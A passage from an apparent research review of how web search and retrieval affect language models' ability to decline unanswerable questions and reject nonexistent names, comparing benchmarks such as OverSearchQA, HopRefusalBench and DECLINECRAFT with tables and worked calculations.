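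Citation errors are the closest to this report's subject, because a made-up paper is a nonexistent thing that the model itself has introduced. Such errors send people to archives to look for journals that do not exist. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a false or mismatched source from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. A model that copies its citations from search results has much less need to invent them.

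Search reduced the second kind of error less. GPT-5.2 still misreported its sources in 51.6% of research claims with search, down from 73.8% without it. Fan and colleagues attribute some of these errors to papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model can confirm that a paper exists from its title in those results, but it needs the text to report what the paper says.

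So web search makes one way that assistants introduce nonexistent things into a conversation much less common. This doesn't show that they will object when the user introduces something nonexistent. A model can drop its own claim if it finds no source for it, but when a user asks about an invented paper, the model must reject what the user has told it.

### Error rates from developers

Developers publish error rates too, though these seldom isolate the effect of search. Google's FACTS tests include one of recall from memory and another of answers with web search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 30.6% to 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 76.4% to 83.8%. These are separate tests, so the differences reflect the tasks as well as the search tool. Both also measure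 whether a model gives correct answers, which is little evidence of what it does when no answer exists.

On easier material, search can remove few errors because models already make few without it. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for five of the company's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 generation, on three tests of long factual answers with browsing on. Two of the three tests come from LongFact, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can get down to about 1% on LongFact without browsing. They point out that such tests tend to ask about topics that are extensively documented online. A model therefore rarely encounters an unfamiliar name in these tests.

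OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* also measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5's thinking model got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3, and 4.8% of its replies had at least one major error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. The newer model didn't reduce errors by saying much less, since it averaged 7.2 correct claims per reply and o3 averaged 7.7. But every model in the chart had browsing on, so the figures don't show whether search itself reduces errors.

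Error rates for ordinary traffic can also reveal little about how a model handles nonexistent things. Suppose one question in 500 is about something that does not exist, and the assistant makes up an answer every time. Those answers would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the share of replies with a major error, so a model with a published rate of 4.8% could be getting all such questions wrong or all of them right. A developer could find out by testing the model on the same mix of invented names and obscure real ones, first with browsing on and then with it off.

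## The case that search makes models worse at declining to answer

Two research groups have asked models the same unanswerable questions with and without a search tool, although few of the questions contain invented names. In both studies, most models declined less often when they could search.

Search could plausibly make models worse at declining to answer because most questions have answers and a search usually finds them. Training often rewards a correct final answer, so a model may learn to treat a search as a step toward answering, and a failed search as a reason to try again. Search also gives a model that recalls nothing about a name something to build an answer from, since it can adapt a passage about something similar.

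### Matched questions with and without search

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions have answers. The other 594 do not, for one of three reasons:

- 146 ask about something nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
- 192 contain a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
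- 256 leave out necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, took the unanswerable questions from existing tests and removed those that a search might make answerable. For example, they removed a question about when the character JJ died in the television series *Outer Banks*. JJ was alive when an earlier team labeled the question unanswerable, but a newer page might report his death. The researchers then matched the remaining questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

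With search, a model could send up to ten queries to a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. Each query returned three passages of about 100 words. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies. It counted "I don't know", a request for clarification, or a correction of the premise as an abstention. A denial such as "Tigers don't lay eggs" therefore counted as a successful abstention.

Search raised mean accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered mean abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper describes this 7-percentage-point drop as 12.8%, which is its size relative to the original 54.7%. The actual drop may be slightly smaller than 7 points, because the nine no-search rates in the paper's table average 53.6%, not 54.7%.

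Most of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined to answer 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and only 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Seven of the eight declined less often with search, while Kimi K2's rate rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

| Why the question has no answer | Nine models, no search | Nine models, search | Without Hermes3-3B, no search | Without Hermes3-3B, search |
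|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |
| All three | 54.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Search made almost no difference to how well the eight models declined questions that nobody can answer, but it made them about 4 points worse on each of the other two kinds. Questions with false premises are the closest of the three to questions about nonexistent things, so the 4-point loss is the most relevant figure from this part of the study.

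An effect that small could depend on the grading. When a person checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's replies, the judge agreed with 84 of the person's labels. Also, under the judge's instructions for replies that involve searching, expressing doubt does not count as abstaining if the model then continues to search or answer. That rule may have reduced the number of abstentions counted in the search condition.

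Search can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied from memory that dragons are mythical. After one search, it instead named the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, and explained that they eat small rodents, reversing the question to fit the pages it had found.

Another question was who won "rookie of the year" at the 2021 Mnet Asian Music Awards, which had no award by that name. Qwen3 235B answered from memory that the award didn't exist, but after four searches it named LaMelo Ball, a basketball player who had won the NBA's award by that name. Kimi K2 replied from memory that nobody has verified a location for Atlantis, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often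 it happens.

A test of longer conversations gives some support to the idea that models are more likely to attempt a question after answering earlier ones successfully. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, the only model in this test, up to eight other questions before the one they scored. When the earlier questions all had answers, the model became less likely to abstain on the last one as the conversation grew. When none of them did, its abstention rate stayed roughly stable.

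### Results with live web search

In the comparison closest to ordinary use, six of the nine models searched the live web. They also searched three fixed collections: the 2025 copy of Wikipedia, a 2018 copy, and C5, a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia's content removed. The first row below is calculated from the paper's separate results for the six models without search.

| What the models could search | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
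|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| C5 | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

Live search lowered abstention by about 6 points, while the current copy of Wikipedia lowered it by about 2. All six models declined to answer less often with the live web than without search, by 4 to 8 points. Hermes3-3B is not among the six, so this result does not depend on it.

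The live web also produced the highest accuracy on answerable questions. The paper suggests that the web has more answers than Wikipedia but also more conflicting material, which makes it harder to recognize that a question has no answer. The abstention rate with C5 was close to that with current Wikipedia, perhaps because consistently poor results make a missing answer more obvious. But the models used 3.6 times as much computation per correct response with C5, partly because they kept searching. The experiment does not test either explanation for the abstention rates.

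Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people ask. Live search raised scores by 12.5 points on answerable questions and lowered them by 6 on unanswerable ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, search is better overall unless more than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable, which is true for few users. But a fabricated court case can do more harm than a missing answer, so for someone who checks doubtful citations all day, the 6-point loss may matter more than the 12.5-point gain.

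The paper does not break down the live-web results by type of question. Its only separate figures for false premises come from the fixed copy of Wikipedia.

### Questions with several steps

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 889 questions with two to five steps each. One step in each question is defective because it involves an unknown fact, a false premise or missing context. The researchers built the questions by following links between Wikipedia pages and put the defective step at the beginning, middle or end.

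One question is about the most valuable sports team in the same league as the team Bo Jackson currently plays for. Jackson retired in the 1990s, so he has no current team. Kimi K2.5 pointed this out when it answered from memory. With search, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated him as a current player, and named the most valuable team in the White Sox's league.

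The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and did not tell them that they could decline. A reply counted as a correct refusal only if it identified what was wrong with the question, such as a false premise, so "I'm not sure" did not count. This rule had little effect on the scores, because 85% to 98% of refusals with search, depending on the model, gave the right reason.

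In the table, "answered anyway" means the model replied as though the question were sound. "No final reply" means it used all eight searches and returned nothing. The rest are replies that declined for a wrong or vague reason.

| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, search | Answered anyway, no search | Answered anyway, search | No final reply, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
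| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 58.7% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 64.2% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 72.0% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
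| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |
| Mean of the ten | 33.1% | 23.0% | 60.6% | 43.8% | 31.2% |

Correct refusals fell for nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3.5 397B, had the best score with search, but it handled only 42.9% of the questions correctly.

The paper also tracks individual questions. Depending on the model, search overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of the correct refusals that the model had made without it. It rescued between 4.2% and 16.9% of the questions that the model had previously got wrong. These two ranges make search look more damaging than it was, because they are shares of different totals. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 36.4% overturned and 9.9% rescued:

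correct refusals that survived: 28.5% × (1 − 0.364) = 18.1%

failures that search rescued: 71.5% × 0.099 = 7.1%

correct refusals with search: 18.1% + 7.1% = 25.2%

Out of 889 questions, GPT-5.4 lost about 92 correct refusals with search and gained about 63. That ratio is about three to two, far below the almost four to one that the rates of 36.4% and 9.9% seem to suggest. Some of these changes might have occurred without search, since a model can answer the same question differently and the researchers ran each question only once in each condition.

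The table also complicates the claim that search leads models to make things up. With search, the share of questions that models answered when they should have declined fell on average from 60.6% to 43.8%, and it rose for only two models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 35B. Both correct refusals and fabrications declined mostly because models used up their searches without writing a reply.

Among runs that ended in a final reply, the ten models refused correctly in 33.4% of cases with search and 33.1% without it. The comparison is rough, because the models may have run out of searches on the harder questions. The developer of a commercial assistant would probably make the model reply once it reached the search limit, but the experiment does not show whether the model would then refuse or fabricate an answer.

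GPT-5.4 fits the original argument better, since it almost always finished and fabricated slightly more often with search. One question asks, in roundabout terms, for the release date of Isaac Newton's first number-one pop hit. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough information to show that the question made no sense. The model then generated about 15,000 more tokens and gave the release date of "Magic", by Olivia Newton-John.

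Other models did this too. In the runs where the researchers found that a retrieved page had exposed the defect, models searched further and then answered anyway 16% to 42% of the time, depending on the model. So models sometimes answered even though their input contained the information needed to decline.

With search, every model correctly refused most often when a question had a false premise, at rates from 17.1% to 59.0%. The rates were 11.0% to 27.4% for unknown facts and 1.2% to 11.6% for missing context. According to the paper, false premises are easier because a retrieved page can contradict them, whereas few pages state that a fact is unknown. This is only mildly encouraging for questions about nonexistent things. Bo Jackson is well documented, so a page can contradict the claim that he still plays, but an invented bookstore has no page to show that it doesn't exist. The paper does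 not break down the no-search results by these categories, so it does not show whether search did less harm on false premises.

The models also refused correctly more often when the defect came last. GPT-5.4 did so on 38.5% of those questions, but on only 7.8% of those with the defect in the middle, where the sensible beginning and the later step may make the problem easier to miss. Qwen3.5 397B refused correctly on 51.5% of two-step questions, compared with 35.4% of five-step ones. Most everyday questions are shorter than the ones tested, so ordinary users would probably see higher rates.

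The old Wikipedia copy does not seem to explain the results. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5 397B a 2019 copy that matched the links behind the questions, its score rose only from 42.9% to 44.4%. A greater concern is that two of the tested models also helped run the test, with DeepSeek V4 Pro building the questions and GLM-5.1 grading the replies. Neither did well, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism, and a human reviewer agreed with the grader on 75 of 86 labels. The test also has no answerable questions, so it cannot detect whether models decline questions they should answer.

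### Models that search well but rarely decline

A third study, *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked at what models do when they fail to find the evidence they need. Each of its 200 questions requires a model to follow a chain of Wikipedia pages, with each link hidden so that the model can reach the next page only through the one before. For example, to find out who Kane Cornes's father is, a model may have to go through his brother and his brother's stepmother.

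Every question has an answer, but a model that misses a page may lack the facts to give it. In that case it should decline. The researchers tracked which pages each model visited and also checked whether it already knew the missing facts. They combined two requirements, declining when evidence is missing and not declining otherwise, into one score:

refusal score = 2 × justified refusals / (questions with missing evidence + all refusals)

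Among the 25 models in *Demystifying Deep Search*, ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 Flash scored highest, with 53.95% out of a possible 100%. GPT-5 scored 8.89% and o3-Pro 9.37%. Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba developed specifically for long research tasks, scored zero.

GPT-5's result shows how these scores differ from refusal rates. It had the necessary evidence for 79% of the questions and lacked it for the other 42. A model scores 8.89% if it declines three questions and two of those refusals are justified, since 2 × 2 / (42 + 3) = 0.0889. If that is how GPT-5 got its score, it attempted 40 of the 42 questions for which it lacked evidence.

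The models that were best at finding answers were often the worst at declining to answer. GPT-5 and o3-Pro answered 50.5% and 56.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 13.5% for Doubao 1.6 Flash. Grok 4 was more balanced, with 50.5% correct and a refusal score of 37.63%, so a model that searches well can still decline to answer.

This is weaker evidence against search than the two paired comparisons, because the models never answered the full set without a search tool and might have guessed just as often from memory. It does show that when a search doesn't find enough to answer the question, capable models often don't say so.

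### Chatbots and false news stories

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks the leading commercial chatbots about false claims in the news. Many of these claims describe events that never took place, although web pages report them.

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots declined to answer 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of replies that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard connects both changes to web search. Chatbots that had previously said an event was too recent for their training data began looking it up, and sometimes trusted unreliable pages.

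NewsGuard sorts replies into false claims, non-responses and debunks. The share of debunks, calculated from the other two, rose from 51% to 65%. As non-responses disappeared, the chatbots both repeated and corrected more false claims. Among replies that took a position, the share repeating the false claim rose from 26% to 35%, so the chatbots answered more often but less reliably.

It is hard to tell how much search contributed to this increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also changed their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose the most, from 0% to 46%. Perplexity was already a search-based product in 2024, so adding search cannot explain its result. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years.

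The results also vary from month to month. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated 20% of the false claims and declined 5% of the prompts, for a combined failure rate of 25%, down from 40% in June. That one-month drop of 15 points is nearly as large as the 17-point rise in false claims over the year.

Chatbots did better in a later test. In July 2026, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. A reply counted only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

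Half of the questions assumed that the false story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. But when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in *Le Point*, a magazine that had published no such report, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

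The 2026 test used different questions and fewer chatbots than the 2025 audit, so the two do not establish a trend. NPR also did not test the chatbots without search. But its results make it hard to argue that web access generally leads chatbots to accept false premises, at least when a search can find corrections that fact-checkers have published.

### False descriptions and invented names

Hardly any of the questions in these studies contain an invented name like Storyhouse. Most of the false premises are about real things, such as tigers or Bo Jackson, so the results may not apply to questions about a book or person that doesn't exist.

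The two situations are alike in some ways. "The team Bo Jackson currently plays for" and "Isaac Newton's first number-one hit" both refer to nothing that exists, so the right response to either is a denial, as it can be for Storyhouse. The dragon and music-award questions are even closer, because in each case search led the model to a real thing with a similar name. The same could happen with an invented name made of ordinary words.

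Questions about real people and questions about invented names differ in how much the model knows beforehand. A model that knows who Newton was can reject his pop career from memory, so search can turn a correct reply into a wrong one. With an invented name, the model's reply is often wrong even without search. Mistral 7B accepted most of the invented names in the HalluLens test, so search could hardly make it much worse, but it could do far more harm to Llama 3.1 405B, which accepted few.

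The losses in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect is for invented names. Search could even help a model that tends to describe whatever a user names, if the lack of a match is noticeable in the results. The risk is greater for a cautious model that would have said "I don't know of it" without search and now receives several pages about something almost identical.

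## Why the studies disagree, and what further searching does

In DECLINECRAFT, retrieval more than tripled the rate at which models admitted they lacked an answer. In the two paired comparisons used to argue against search, the rate of correct refusals fell. The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, as the table shows. OverSearchQA is the matched question set that Xie and colleagues compiled.

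| | DECLINECRAFT | OverSearchQA | HopRefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should decline | Real Minecraft items newer than the sources | Unknown facts, false premises, missing context | The same three defects, placed in one of two to five steps |
| Correct without search | 17.1% | 54.7% | 33.1% |
| Correct with search | 56.4% | 47.7% | 23.0% |
| Document source | Minecraft wiki, March 2025 | Wikipedia, August 2025 (six models also searched the live web) | Wikipedia, 2018 |
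| Search rounds | One, which runs automatically; up to two more in a separate condition | Up to ten, if the model chooses to search | Up to eight |
| Prompt | Tells the model to refuse if it lacks the answer, and supplies the sentence | No instruction about declining | No instruction about declining |
| Does a denial count as correct? | No | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the actual defect |

### What the scoring rule changes

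The last row follows from what each test asks about, since a denial is right for egg-laying tigers and wrong for copper horse armor.

The difference in scoring does not explain the whole disagreement. When denials count as correct, the gain in DECLINECRAFT shrinks from 39 points to about 21. This rule also brings the starting levels closer, with mean closed-book scores of 49.5% in DECLINECRAFT and 54.7% in OverSearchQA. With search, models rose to 70.2% in DECLINECRAFT and fell to 47.7% in OverSearchQA, so neither the scoring rule nor the starting level is enough to explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

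Whether denials count as abstentions matters more for comparisons between models. Thakur and colleagues found that, with retrieved passages, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models averaged 35.1%. If denials count, the scores are 72.0% and 73.9%. The Qwen3.5 models more often asserted that the item did not exist, which would have been the right reply to an invented name, and they did not make up more answers than Command A.

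The trend over time also depends on the rule. Across the 27 models, release date had no significant association with the strict abstention rate but had a correlation of 0.47 with the lenient rate. Newer models seem to deny more often that things exist. A test of invented names could therefore show steady progress while models also tell users more often that real new products don't exist.

The studies also use different prompts, which can have a large effect. When Xie and colleagues told six models that a question might be unanswerable, mean abstention with search rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, a bigger change than the one they attribute to search. They report the effect of this instruction only for models with search, so it is unclear whether search would still have lowered abstention if the models had received the instruction both with and without search.

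### Does the effect depend on what the model already knows?

Search may help when a model has no information about the subject and do harm when it can already reject the question's premise from memory. None of the three studies tested this, but it is plausible. Pages that list the other four kinds of horse armor can help a model that has no information about the copper kind. If a model can already answer that dragons are mythical, pages about water dragons can only mislead it.

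Some of this effect is simple arithmetic. Let r be the share of questions that a model handles correctly without search, k the share of those correct replies that survive when it searches, and g the share of its failures that search rescues:

score with search = r × k + (1 − r) × g

GPT-5.4's results on HopRefusalBench give a k of 0.636 and a g of 0.099. With those values, search would raise a starting level of 10% to about 15% but lower a starting level of 50% to about 37%. The break-even point is about 21%. Search can therefore appear to help in one test and hurt in another, even when the model's behavior is the same.

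But a low starting level can't produce a gain as large as DECLINECRAFT's. Even if every closed-book abstention survived, retrieval must have rescued at least this share of the failures:

(0.564 − 0.171) / (1 − 0.171) = 0.474

Even under the lenient rule, retrieval corrected at least 41% of wrong replies in DECLINECRAFT. In HopRefusalBench, search corrected between 4.2% and 16.9%, depending on the model. The gap could arise because DECLINECRAFT's items are newer than the models' training data, so the models had no memory of them. It could also come from DECLINECRAFT's ready-made refusal sentence, its wiki's narrow subject, or the models getting one automatic round of passages instead of running their own searches.

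The false premises in OverSearchQA fit the explanation, since search made the eight models other than Hermes3-3B about 4 points worse on them.

Questions with missing context do not fit this explanation. Search also lowered the same eight models' abstention on these questions by about 4 points, although the problem is in the question, not in a false belief or a gap in the model's knowledge. One example was "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, Llama 3.2 3B asked which shooting the user meant. After one search, although the user still had not specified a shooting, it described the 2004 attack at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, where the guitarist "Dimebag" Darrell Abbott was on stage with his band Damageplan.

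The explanation also fits poorly with the results on questions that nobody can answer. Models can often identify a fact as unknown, as Kimi K2 did with the location of Atlantis, so if the explanation were right, search should have done harm on these questions. It made almost no difference on average for the eight models.

An experiment to settle the matter would need two groups of questions for each model. The first would contain false premises that the model rejects every time when asked repeatedly without search. The second would ask about things the model cannot know, such as newly invented names and items released after its training cut-off. The researchers would run both groups again with search off, with one automatic round of searching, and with the model free to search as it chose. They would use the same prompt and document source throughout, and record abstentions, denials and answers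 separately.

The repeat run without search is needed as a baseline. If the replies used to sort the questions served as the baseline instead, chance variation alone would make the first group look worse with search. If the explanation is right, search will lower scores in the first group and raise them in the second. If scores fell in both, the prompt or the documents would be the more likely cause of the disagreement.

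### More passages and more rounds

In DECLINECRAFT, a second round of retrieval made results worse. The model's memory holds no more about the subject after the first round than it did before, so missing knowledge alone should not have caused this.

In the iterative condition, a model read its first five passages and judged whether they were sufficient to answer the question. If it chose "Insufficient", it wrote up to five follow-up questions, and the program added up to five more passages. The model could do this twice before it answered. The mean rate of correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. It fell in all 40 configurations, significantly in 30. Mean accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

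About 4 of the 10 points lost became denials and 6 became made-up answers. The lenient rate also fell, from 70.2% to 63.9%, so the loss does not depend on how the researchers treated denials. Both iterative rates are still well above the closed-book ones.

For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on the Sulfur Cube question after one round. Further rounds brought up the page on the Magma Cube, a different, older creature, and the model replied that the Magma Cube is "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and comes in three sizes.

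In the extra rounds, the model had more text to read, wrote new queries, and filled in a form about what else to look up, which had no option for "the wiki may not cover this". To see how much the amount of text mattered, Thakur and colleagues gave 11 models ten passages in a single round. Mean abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. More text may therefore account for a good part of the drop in abstention, but iterative retrieval could supply up to 15 passages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of the follow-up queries.

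A separate test of eight models varied the number of passages more finely. These are the means of the results for each model:

| Passages in one round | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

As models received more passages, abstention fell fairly steadily, while the gains in accuracy soon shrank. Going from one passage to two lowered abstention by 2.5 points and raised accuracy by almost 10. Going from five to ten lowered abstention by another 2.5 points but raised accuracy by less than 2. Individual models varied, however, and Qwen3 32B abstained slightly more often with ten passages than with five.

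Better search tools had a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues added query rewriting, in which a model turns the question into three short queries, and reranking, in which another model reorders the 20 best passages by relevance. With both, mean abstention across 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Abstention fell for every model, but only 3 of the 60 comparisons between the default search and an alternative were statistically significant, so the effect on any one model is uncertain.

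The simplest search method, which only matches words, produced the most abstentions (a mean of 59.4%) and the lowest accuracy (about 66%). Perhaps a better search returns passages that look more like an answer, whether or not the wiki contains one, while word matching for an unknown item more often returns text that is plainly about something else.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini, using the model's built-in search tool. When they raised the limit on searches from 0 to 19, abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply when one search was allowed and levelled off at a limit of about seven. The average of the two scores rose from 57.4% with no search to a peak of almost 61% at a limit of three, then slipped to 60% at nineteen.

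Meanwhile, the number of tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120. This count includes the text a model reads and the searches it makes, converted into an equivalent number of generated tokens. Almost all the extra tokens used after the first three searches were wasted.

OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which searches at length to write reports, was more accurate and abstained less often than either o4-mini or GPT-4o-mini. It used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, more than 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. These are three different products, though, so the extra searching may not be the only reason the deep research version abstained less often.

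### Longer reasoning and longer conversations

A model can also reason for longer. DECLINECRAFT tested 13 models both with and without written reasoning. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The fall was significant for 8 models, and no model improved significantly.

When reasoning was turned on, more than half of the lost abstentions became denials. In 372 cases, a model that had said it did not know switched to saying that the item did not exist, while only 51 cases went the other way. A model that lists every kind of horse armor it remembers may assume the list is complete and conclude that copper horse armor does not exist.

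This result depends on the scoring rule. If denials count as correct, reasoning raises the mean by 1.9 points, with significant gains for five models and losses for three. So reasoning might do no harm or even help with invented names, though for new items it replaces "I do not know" with a false statement.

With retrieved passages, reasoning changed mean abstention by less than one point because increases in some models offset decreases in others. Abstention rose by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven. For example, it rose from 35.0% to 63.4% in Qwen3 8B and fell from 83.3% to 65.0% in Gemma 4 31B. A developer would have to test a particular model to find out how reasoning affects its abstention.

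The evidence from OverSearchQA is weaker. Xie and colleagues ran o4-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it abstained on 46.6%, 46.2% and 45.4% of the 594 unanswerable questions, a total drop of about seven replies. The increase in cost per correct response was much clearer, since it nearly tripled.

Conversation length matters mainly because of what was asked earlier. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on the final question after a run of answerable questions, and also after a random mix of answerable and unanswerable ones. Most real conversations consist mostly of answerable questions, so a user who asks about an invented book late in a long chat may be less likely to be told it doesn't exist than one who asks about it first. However, the final questions in the test were not specifically about invented things.

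### Whether the model searches at all

A score "with search" can describe a model that had a search tool but didn't use it. Retrieval was automatic in DECLINECRAFT, but in OverSearchQA the model decided whether to search. For six models, Xie and colleagues counted the searches behind correct replies, including correct abstentions, and found an average of 0.62 per question, so at least 38% of those replies involved no search. Mistral Small 24B searched least, averaging 0.24, and its overall abstention rate fell by only about 1 point when it had the tool. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83 searches, and its rate fell by about 6 points. Qwen3 235B searched as often as GPT-4o-mini but its rate barely fell, so search frequency only partly explains the drop.

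Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested whether two commercial models would search for information they lacked. He wrote 288 questions about facts that had changed after the models' knowledge cut-offs, such as who currently leads a company. The prompt did not encourage searching, and each model could search at most twice. GPT-5 mini searched for 87.5% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91.0%. They tried to answer the other 36 and 26 questions, respectively, from outdated memory and got none right.

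Words like "currently" strongly hinted to these models that they should search. A question about the novels at the Storyhouse bookstore contains no such hint, and a model may not look up the name if it is familiar. Kale's questions all have answers, so they don't show how often that happens.

The models were less accurate when they searched twice than when they searched once. This is weaker evidence against further searching than the o4-mini results, because the models chose when to search again and probably did so on the harder questions.

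Kale also concludes that search makes models overconfident, but his figures do not fully support this. With search, the average gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.27, up from 0.10 without it. The model was right 84.6% of the time, and confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence alone could produce a gap of at most 0.154. If the 0.27 and the 84.6% cover the same questions, the model must have been underconfident about some answers.

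A model can also search mainly to confirm what it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 models on questions that require many searches. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in an older test, BrowseComp, without any tools. When models searched, they based more than half of their queries on their own reasoning rather than on anything they had found, and they used relevant evidence less than a third of the time.

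The researchers then kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell to 8.0%, far below its score from memory, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. These models dropped correct answers when a search did not confirm them. This fits the idea that search can override correct memory, although here the models were using memory to answer a question, not to refute it. Accuracy counts wrong answers and admissions of failure the same way, so the drop doesn't show which of them replaced the correct answers.

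The same habit could help when something does not exist. A model that falsely remembers an invented journal might drop it when a search finds nothing, or it might equally keep searching until it finds a similar title. The new test the paper is named after cannot show which happens, because all 335 of its questions have answers. Each question depends on a fact from the 90 days before it was written, so models can't rely on memory to answer it. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With live web search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than they had on BrowseComp.

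### Invented names on the live web

The most direct test would be to ask models about invented names with live web search on and then off. None of the studies described so far ran this test. HalluLens and PhantomBench have thousands of invented names but compare models without search. HalluHard has both invented names and web search, but it reports the effect of search only for other questions. Most of the live-web questions in OverSearchQA are about real things.

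HalluLens could supply part of the design, since Bang and colleagues' prompts and scoring would also work with search on. A version with search would also need obscure real names, to catch a model that finds nothing and wrongly denies that they exist. It would have to record whether the model searched, since a correct denial from memory is no evidence that search helped.

The researchers would also need new names, because the paper describing *Penapis lusitanica* and the Storyhouse bookstore as invented is now on the web. A model that found it could give the right answer without having to interpret an empty search.

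## What a web search returns for a thing that does not exist

A search for something that does not exist often returns plenty of results. If no page mentions it, the search tool returns pages about something similar, and the model has to detect the difference. If someone has published pages that describe it as real, the tool returns those, and the model has to identify them as false.

### How a search lands on a neighbor

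Most search tools rank pages by the words they share with the query, by similar meaning, or both. DECLINECRAFT's default search of the frozen Minecraft wiki uses both. Thakur and colleagues describe its settings in enough detail to trace what happens when someone searches for a name that isn't in the wiki.

The word-matching half uses a standard formula called BM25. It ignores very common words such as "the" and adds up a contribution from each remaining word in the query:

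contribution = rarity × 2.5f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average passage length. Rarity is higher for words that occur in fewer passages. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once contributes exactly its rarity.

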